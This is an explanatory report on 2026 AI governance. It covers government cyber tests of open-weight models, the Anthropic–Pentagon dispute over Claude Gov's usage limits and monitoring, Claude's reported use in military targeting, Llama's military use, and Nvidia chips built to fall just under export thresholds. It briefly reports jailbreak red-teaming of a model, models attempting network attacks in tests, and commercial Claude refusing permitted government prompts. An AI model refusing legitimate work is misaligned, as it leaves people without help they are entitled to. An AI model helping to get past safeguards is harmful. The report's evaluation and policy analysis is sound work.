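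In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due for release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or network attacks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
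|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench flaws used to run arbitrary code | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had initial access. Their simulation had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route to the target, so the result provides little evidence about attacks on well-protected networks.

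The network attack is TLO, the simulation that Anterola and colleagues use for their proposed minimum threshold. One success in ten would put Kimi K3 over that threshold and require stronger safeguards. A company could respond by adding filters to a closed model or restricting access to it, but Moonshot would have had to act before it published the weights.

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on the test. UK AISI found a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It had not tuned its setup to get the most out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the newer GLM-5.3 leads the open models on Epoch AI's index. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months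 behind across several fields and thought the gap was widening.

All of these estimates are under a year. A company can use filters and vetting to limit misuse of its own dangerous model, but similar abilities may be freely available within months, so defenders have only a short time to find and repair flaws first.

### Rating by marginal risk

The argument for rating a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people can already do with existing tools, is that withholding a model may achieve little if similar help is already free. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, attackers could have turned to DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2, while researchers and companies that need to run a model on their own computers would have lost a useful option, like the one Hugging Face's incident responders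 turned to in July 2026.

Tse and colleagues recommend the heaviest scrutiny for open models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter measures for those well below it. But attackers can't freely use closed frontier models, because the developers filter requests and vet customers. An open model that trails Mythos by six months may still be the best hacking model available without restrictions. For attackers who can't get past those restrictions, the marginal risk from releasing it depends on the best open model already available, not on Mythos.

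Nathan Lambert, a writer on open models, has argued that even a large step would be tolerable. In early autumn, Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the original Mythos and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. Lambert argued that an open release of Mythos in April would therefore have accelerated existing cyber risks without creating a new kind of disaster. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word.

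A quiet month was not strong evidence, because attackers need time to turn a flaw into an operation. Lambert describes an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 helped create a website that could steal files from visitors who used Firefox, though an attacker would still have to lure people to the site. The events of October do not show how much open models contributed, because attackers and defenders were also using closed models.

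The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a dangerous level of ability starts at 60 points on some test and the best open model scores 40. Five developers then release models that each beat the previous best by four points. Each developer can accurately describe its own contribution as small, but the fifth model reaches 60.

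Recent releases have followed this pattern, though in unequal steps. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking improved on the previous open-weight frontier. GLM-5.2 later took the lead, Kimi K3 overtook it in cybersecurity a month after that, and GLM-5.3 then moved ahead on Epoch AI's index. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach High or Critical this way, without any clear jump. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative change periodically, but no single developer is responsible for the total.

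A fixed baseline, like the one in OpenAI's High tier for biology, solves this problem for the label. An open model's class should depend on whether it crosses a fixed threshold after serious retraining. Marginal risk can still inform the release decision, provided the developer states which freely available models it compared the model with. A developer could then rate a model High and release it anyway because equivalent help was already public, but nobody could use that argument to call the model low-risk.

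A developer that is unsure of a model's class can delay publishing the weights, which it cannot undo. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, citing dual-use risks, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then widened access through its own service and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. During the early stages, it could still have changed the safeguards or stopped the release.

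## Civilian AI models in military use

A model is usually "civilian" only because its developer forbids military use in a licence, usage policy or contract. An army can summarise intercepted messages with the same model that a law firm uses to summarise contracts, without changing the model's weights. Some companies build separate variants for military customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. However, the two limits that led to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 were set only in written terms, not in the model itself.

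### How Claude Gov differs from ordinary Claude

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. Anthropic's public announcement that June, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), says that access is limited to customers who work in classified environments and that the models went through the same safety testing as other Claude models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product as saying that the models can run in top secret environments. TechRadar's *Anthropic is building new Claude AI models specifically for US national security* reports that Anthropic modified them to "refuse less" when they handle classified data. An ordinary model may decline to work on a document marked secret, a sensible default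 for the public that would hinder an intelligence analyst.

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon, described more of the differences.

| Layer of protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably | Similar training, with fewer refusals of classified material |
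| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | General policy | Fewer restrictions; allows offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence |

The known technical differences made Claude Gov more permissive than the public product. Two uses remained forbidden throughout: lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Lin found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model, so the remaining restrictions depended on the Pentagon's compliance.

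Using the wrong variant of a model can cause problems, though. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using commercial Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The government's lawyers later repeatedly cited the incident as evidence against Anthropic.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

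For more than a year, the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's usage restrictions as a danger. Its counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on autonomous killing and mass surveillance.

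In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. At a meeting on 24 February, he told Anthropic's leaders that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department, and gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its contracts, or the department might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without its usage restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

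Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, giving those that relied on it six months to do so. Hegseth announced the designation the same day. The formal decision followed on 3 March under two laws. On 4 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by email that the two sides were "very close here".

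Michael had also written the four-page memo that justified the designation. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also accused Anthropic of seeking a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either ban.

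The memo's other complaint was that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. An Anthropic executive had raised the matter with a software vendor, but the record doesn't show whether the concern was about Claude's reliability, the law or something else. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

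### Two courts, two laws

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Section 3252 of Title 10, the law at issue, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

The technical evidence contradicted much of Michael's memo. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The model doesn't change by itself, so Anthropic would have to train a new one to change its behaviour, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test that model before approving it for operations. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and argued instead that it could not trust the company. Lin noted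 reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, weeks after the Pentagon had labelled the company a risk.

A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. RedState reports that this law applies to "any person" and covers technology that someone may "manipulate" to disrupt its function. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic deliberately manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority didn't doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

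Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The majority had a point about motive, since a unit whose software refuses an order during an attack is in the same danger whatever the developer intended. But the evidence that Claude Gov would do this was weak. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This appears to be the CDC incident, which involved the commercial model. The court also relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms, which concerns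 the contract rather than the software.

The majority's reading would also cover most leading AI models, because their developers train them to refuse some requests. In practice, the label distinguishes Anthropic from its competitors by the contract terms Anthropic would accept, and indicates little about how its model behaves.

The two rulings can stand together because they interpret different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.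 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Claude's reported role in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth announced the designation. The six-month transition had just begun, so the Pentagon could still use Claude.

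The main account of Claude's role comes from the press. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals to classify targets, recommend weapons and prepare strike plans. Claude, embedded in Maven, reportedly ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Military Times also cites a *Washington Post* report that Maven helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

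Anthropic announced in 2025 that Palantir had built Claude into defence work on classified networks. It said the purpose was to process and analyse large amounts of complex data, which may or may not include choosing targets.

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, including over 100 children under 12. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall, built sometime between 2013 and 2016, separated the two.

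Press reports mostly attribute the strike to old data. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* relays Bloomberg's account of a Pentagon inquiry, which cites officials familiar with the findings. An intelligence analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military facility. The officials also blamed rushed targeting and heavy reliance on AI, but former military officials quoted by Military Times said humans, not AI, were to blame.

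Palantir says there is no evidence that its Maven software was at fault for the strike, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* in September 2026. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the reports about the database are consistent with it.

In June, Amodei made a narrower statement, saying he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He neither confirmed nor denied that Claude was involved. His statement is believable because Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts.

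No public evidence shows whether Claude ranked the school as a target, drafted a justification for hitting it or processed any information about it. The reports also do not establish that an AI system chose the target by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said people kept final authority over what to attack. The prompts and outputs from that day could show what role, if any, Claude played, but the Pentagon has not released its full inquiry.

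Blaming only the humans or only the AI may be too simple. If a database wrongly lists a school as a military base, a model could rank the target exactly as instructed and the strike would still hit a school. But AI also changes how much checking people can do. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many teams were presumably working at once, and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war, so the average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each decision. Still, speeding up every other step makes it tempting to shorten the human check too.

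The reported use probably didn't break Anthropic's terms, which banned lethal autonomous warfare, because Claude was reportedly advising people who made the final decisions. But that ban doesn't by itself determine how carefully a person has to check a recommendation before approving it. An officer who accepts every target on a ranked list formally complies, even though the software has in effect chosen the targets.

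### Meta's ban on military use of Llama

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama for military use. Anyone could download the Llama model, but Meta's acceptable use policy forbade military use and espionage. The researchers designed their version, ChatBIT, to gather and process intelligence and to support operational decisions.

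Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised. It also argued that a single outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. The second argument was fair in ChatBIT's case. The researchers had trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogue records, and their paper didn't show that anyone had put it into service. But the reply also showed the limits of Meta's ban, since the company could declare the use a violation but couldn't take the weights back.

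A few days after the report, Meta made an exception to its policy for US defence and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It gave similar permission to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These exceptions made Llama available for military work without any change to the model. An American contractor and a Chinese military laboratory could run identical copies, though only the contractor had Meta's permission.

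Meta widened the exception in September 2025 to more allies in Europe and Asia, and to NATO and EU institutions. The same month, the US government's purchasing agency approved Llama for use across federal agencies. Chinese military researchers also gained strong domestic alternatives. Reuters reported in October 2025 that procurement notices from the Chinese military often named DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek had released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which does not ban military use, so Chinese laboratories no longer had to break a licence to use a good open-weight model for military work.

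### Why a developer loses sight of its model

OpenAI can monitor its Daybreak customers because it runs the models itself. Military use prevents this monitoring in several ways, which often occur together.

Intermediaries separate the developer from the user. Anthropic supplies a model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, which builds it into a larger product. An officer who uses Maven may never deal with Claude directly. Anthropic knows that Palantir is its partner, but not necessarily which command is using the product or for what purpose. The Pentagon may not know which parts of a contractor's software depend on a particular model, which makes removing that model difficult.

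Developers cannot see the records of how their models are used on classified networks. Claude Gov's monitoring system assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. Even an employee with a security clearance would not automatically be entitled to see the details of an operation. The secrecy is reasonable, since a log of an army's questions to an AI model would reveal the army's plans.

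A developer that releases its model's weights for download may not know that a particular user exists. Meta appears to have had no special knowledge of ChatBIT, which became publicly known because its makers published a paper. A laboratory that kept its work secret could have done the same unnoticed. Technical methods for checking use might one day give developers more information, but the holder of the weights would have to cooperate.

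A usage policy can have some effect even without monitoring, because government lawyers and contractors read contracts and many will avoid an open breach. The Pentagon was determined to remove two clauses that Anthropic could not enforce, which suggests that it expected them to constrain its own staff. But when a developer says that a customer has complied, it is mostly repeating what the customer promised.

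### Who should set the limits

The developers' best argument is that they know how their models fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that Anthropic had based its proposals on studying the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". An officer who has watched a model perform well for months may not know that it makes serious errors in unfamiliar situations. Aircraft manufacturers publish speed and load limits, and air forces don't regard this as interference with command.

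Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not designed to address. Whether the law protects privacy well enough is a political question, on which an AI company has no special authority. Anthropic is well placed to judge a separate, technical fault, which is that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

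The government holds that those accountable for the use of force should decide how to use it. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that "military authority and operational control" belong to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Thayer (2026), writing for a policy institute that supports the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden operations, a commander would need to know which model was inside each tool. Calling a company for an exception during combat would be unworkable.

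"All lawful uses" leaves the government's own lawyers to decide what is lawful, often in secret. Voters and legislators can hold officials responsible only if they learn what happened, and the Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry into Minab.

The two sides were closer than their public statements suggested. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin ruled for Anthropic but wrote that the department was free to choose its vendor. The government has the stronger claim to the final say over operations, though the developer's word should carry more weight on what its model can do reliably. A contract could reflect both by listing the tasks and conditions for which the developer vouches for the model. Commanders could go beyond the list without the company's permission, but they would have to record why and who approved it.

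Limits on surveillance belong in legislation. A clause in Anthropic's contract restricts only the use of Claude, and the Pentagon can avoid it by buying from a competitor that has accepted "all lawful uses". If Congress made a form of surveillance illegal, "all lawful uses" would no longer cover it in any supplier's contract.

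## AI chips built to fall below an export threshold

Anthropic and Meta relied on written terms to keep their models out of certain military work. The US government uses numerical thresholds to restrict exports of the chips that train and run such models, aiming to keep advanced computing away from China's armed forces and surveillance agencies. Anyone can compare these thresholds with a chip's specifications. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has responded by designing chips for China that fall just below the thresholds.

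### The 2022 rule and the chips with slower links

The first thresholds came in October 2022, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Exporting a chip to China required a licence, which officials would normally refuse, if the chip met two tests. The first was a performance score:

$$\text{score} = T \times b \geq 4{,}800$$

Here $T$ is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second and $b$ is the bit length of the numbers it works with. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. AI work mostly uses short numbers like these, which the Wassenaar score for computers doesn't count.

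The second test was link speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The threshold was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), counting both directions. Link speed matters because developers train large models across many chips, which have to keep exchanging results. If the links are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting.

Exporters had to use the highest speeds the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, excluding the gain from "sparsity", a technique that skips zeros and can double the advertised figure. NVIDIA's datasheet for its H100 chip lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity. Without sparsity, the speed is half that, about 990 trillion, which gives a score of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

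Nvidia's A800 and H800 were versions of its A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. They kept the computing power of the originals, but Nvidia cut their link speed to 400 GB/s. The rule required a licence only for chips that met both its computing power and link speed thresholds, so the H800 didn't need one. Because the rule required both conditions, Nvidia could choose which property to reduce, and it chose link speed, which its customers could more easily do without.

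DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, the model that fell below Europe's compute threshold, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while data travelled between them. Software can hide some of the delay from a slow link this way, but it can't replace missing computing power. The link test therefore didn't restrict computing power, which mattered more for training than link speed.

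### What changed in 2023

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. The new rule dropped the link test, around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. It kept the performance score under the name "total processing performance" (TPP) and added a second measure, performance density:

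$$\text{TPP} = T \times b \qquad\qquad \text{density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{A}$$

$A$ is the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only parts made with modern transistor designs. The density measure is meant to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. If a manufacturer cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would score about 3,950, below 4,800, but the rule would still cover it because its density would still be about 19.

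The rule has two levels of control for data-centre chips going to China.

| TPP | Density | What the exporter must do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Get a licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Get a licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notify the government and wait up to 25 days for an objection |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notify the government and wait up to 25 days for an objection |

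A chip that its manufacturer has not "designed or marketed" for data centres is exempt from these controls if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800. If its TPP is 4,800 or more, the exporter can use the notification procedure. The government added the exemption to keep the controls from covering more and more ordinary consumer chips as those chips became faster.

This rule classifies a product by the purpose for which the manufacturer designed and advertised it, whereas the rule on hacking tools depends on what the exporter knows about the user's plans. Gaming cards therefore keep their classification even if a buyer installs a thousand of them in a warehouse.

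### Two worked examples

Nvidia designed the H20, a data-centre chip, for the 2023 rule. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* gives its speed as 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

$$148 \times 16 = 2{,}368$$

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the 2,400 line. Because the last row of the table applies from a TPP of 1,600, the chip also had to keep its density below 3.2, which required more than 740 square millimetres of silicon (2,368 ÷ 3.2). The H100, which has the same Hopper architecture, measures 814. If the H20 is the same size, its density is about 2.9, and under these thresholds Nvidia needed neither a licence nor a notification. The density limit stops manufacturers from packing a lot of computing power into a small chip, but Nvidia could meet it by using a large chip for relatively little computation.

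Outsiders can't easily confirm the H20's speed. In the Nvidia forum thread *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a prospective buyer asked where to find official specifications and was referred to the sales team.

The RTX 4090D is a gaming card, so it had to stay below 4,800. Nvidia's specifications for the original RTX 4090 give about 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity:

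$$661 \times 8 \approx 5{,}290$$

To get below the export threshold, Nvidia had to reduce the RTX 4090's computing speed by at least 9%. TweakTown calls the result "slightly cut-down" and says some Chinese companies had been taking RTX 4090s apart to turn them into AI accelerators.

Nvidia's L20 data-centre card uses the same AD102 chip as the RTX 4090, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*. Under the marketing test, Nvidia could sell that chip in China as a gaming card with a TPP just under 4,800, but had to keep the TPP below 2,400 to sell it for data centres without notifying the government. Gaming cards have drawbacks in a data centre, such as less memory, but the rule doesn't measure them.

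### The property that the score missed

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing speed, so it is a poor choice for training a large model from scratch. When running a finished model, however, the limit is often memory speed, because the chip has to read most of the model's parameters from memory for every token it generates. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes per second, and Nvidia's datasheet lists 3.35 for the H100.

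A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, fills 70 gigabytes. When serving one user at a time, the H20 can read the whole model about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so the H20 can write text roughly 19% faster. This is close to the estimate in SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, which put the H20 more than 20% ahead of the H100 at running language models.

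The H20's advantage over the H100 shrinks when a chip serves many users at once. Each time the chip reads the model's parameters, it can use them for all of those users, so computing speed matters more and the H100 performs better. Still, the H20 was much more useful than its score indicated. It also had a link speed of 900 GB/s, more than twice that of the A800, because link speed was no longer a criterion in the 2023 rule.

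Reinforcement learning makes this gap more important because the model generates a great many practice answers during training, and a chip that is good at running models can generate them.

### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration halted H20 exports to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Nvidia told investors in April that the new licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. The government thus controlled properties that the published score left out, but it did so by notifying one company instead of changing the general thresholds.

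In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. The H200 computes as fast as the H100, so its score is nearly seven times the H20's. Nvidia lists its memory speed as 4.8 terabytes per second.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January. Officials now review applications to export a chip to China case by case if the chip is below two limits and the exporter meets a list of conditions.

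| | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for case-by-case review | Below 21,000 | Below 6,500 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 |

AMD's MI325X comes within 1% of the first limit by the company's published figures. The rule names it and Nvidia's H200 as examples, so the government seems to have set these limits to fit existing products. A chip has to be below both limits, so a manufacturer can't make up for very fast memory by reducing computing speed. This makes the rule harder to design around than the 2022 rule.

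The January rule eased licensing for the H200 without changing its export classification. The chip is still controlled, and its score is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, but officials no longer start from a presumption of refusal when they review licence applications.

The conditions cover several things the score can't measure. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay orders from US customers, and total exports of a product to China can't exceed half of what US customers have received, measured in TPP. The rule bars military users, including from remote access. An independent US laboratory must also check each shipment, though it may do so by testing a sample. This is better than relying on advertised specifications, but the laboratory can confirm only what the chip does. The rule relies on the buyer's own procedures to control who uses it.

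The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed on 19 November that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the US government had approved more than 879,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) lists approvals for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD that add up to 272,000 chips, or 31% of those approved. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. That list uses a different test from the export rule's ban on military users, so the approvals may have been lawful, but they make the ban look weak.

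Few H200s seem to have reached China. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) cites a May Reuters report that about ten firms had permission to buy the chips but had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Its more powerful chips, such as the B200, remain off-limits.

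### A new threshold for rented chips

A Chinese company can rent a chip abroad instead of importing it. On 16 November 2026, the US government released a rule on this kind of remote access. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

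The rule adds together the chips in "linked" data centres, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data. A company that rented 700 H200s from each of three unconnected data centres might therefore stay below the threshold at all three. It could easily split the work of answering users' questions between them, though splitting a training run would be difficult. The threshold also counts only TPP, again leaving out memory speed.

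The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-based companies that report their shipments. It exempts remote access used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. It formally rescinds the Biden-era rule that would have controlled the export of some model weights.

### Evasion or compliance

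The argument that Nvidia evaded the controls rests mainly on the controls' stated aim. In the 2022 rule, the government said it wanted to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips for military use, and Nvidia then sold Chinese customers a chip with the H100's full computing power. In a 2023 press release, the government's Bureau of Industry and Security said the density threshold was "designed to preempt future workarounds".

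Nvidia's defenders can reply that a manufacturer that reduces a product's performance to meet a limit is complying with the rule, since the government chose the thresholds and published them so that companies would know what they could sell. The 2023 rule has a separate level for chips slightly below the main threshold, so its drafters had clearly considered such chips. They had also consulted industry advisers extensively about the figures and said they did not want to interfere unduly with trade.

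Designing chips to fall below the threshold is better described as compliance than evasion, though the case is stronger for the H20 than for the H800. The government said it had revised the 2023 figures to cover chips for training AI, and Nvidia gave up about 85% of the H100's computing speed in the H20 to stay below them. The H800 lost much less of the capability that worried the government, but the mistake was in the rule, which exempted any chip with a slow link, however powerful. Evasion better describes smuggling or lying about a buyer. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia's newer B300 chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. Shipping them there without a required licence would be evasion.

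Nvidia's compliance doesn't mean the controls worked. Any company with a large market just below a threshold will look for the most useful product it can sell there, and regulators should expect this when they choose what to measure. Before publishing a threshold, they could ask engineers to design the best possible chip below it and test how well it trains and runs models. This test would probably have exposed the H800 problem in 2022, a year before the government fixed it.

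A secret threshold, like the one for the government's cyber benchmark, would be impractical for chips because exporters have to know whether a chip needs a licence before they ship it. Regulators would do better to publish thresholds for several measures, including memory speed, and to review them whenever a new chip falls just below one.

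## Tests by government institutes and independent auditors

An export official can check a chip by comparing its data sheet with a published threshold, but an outsider has to test an AI model to check a rating like the one OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, and usually needs the company's help to test it properly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments, and private companies and nonprofits also do this work.

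### From access to a published result

Testers can check safeguards on the public version of a model, but its refusals hide some of what the model can do. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers therefore often provide CAISI with models that have reduced safeguards or none. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

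OpenAI gave the nonprofit SecureBio a version of Astra without the trained refusals in biology, along with two configurations with safeguards. Four private companies that specialise in attacking AI safeguards received an interface that showed them which layer had blocked a request. An ordinary user sees only that the request failed, so this feedback makes it much easier to work out what to try next. None of the four companies found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

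Next, the tester tries to elicit the model's full ability by choosing its tools and instructions, how many attempts it gets and how much text it may produce. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, it explicitly told the model to attack and gave it network access.

Testers can compare their results with a threshold, but they often leave this to the model's developer. AISI published what Mythos Preview could do without assigning it a tier, and the security company Irregular did the same for Astra. Outsiders therefore check some of the evidence for a rating, but the developer still decides the rating. If a threshold were defined by a test result, like the minimum cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, an outsider's test could determine whether a model meets it.

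The company also has a lot of influence over the last step, publication. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually grant access to non-public information through custom contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can affect the timing and scope of the test and what the tester publishes. Readers may be unable to tell whether someone softened or withheld an unfavourable result.

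### Two levels of ability under one name

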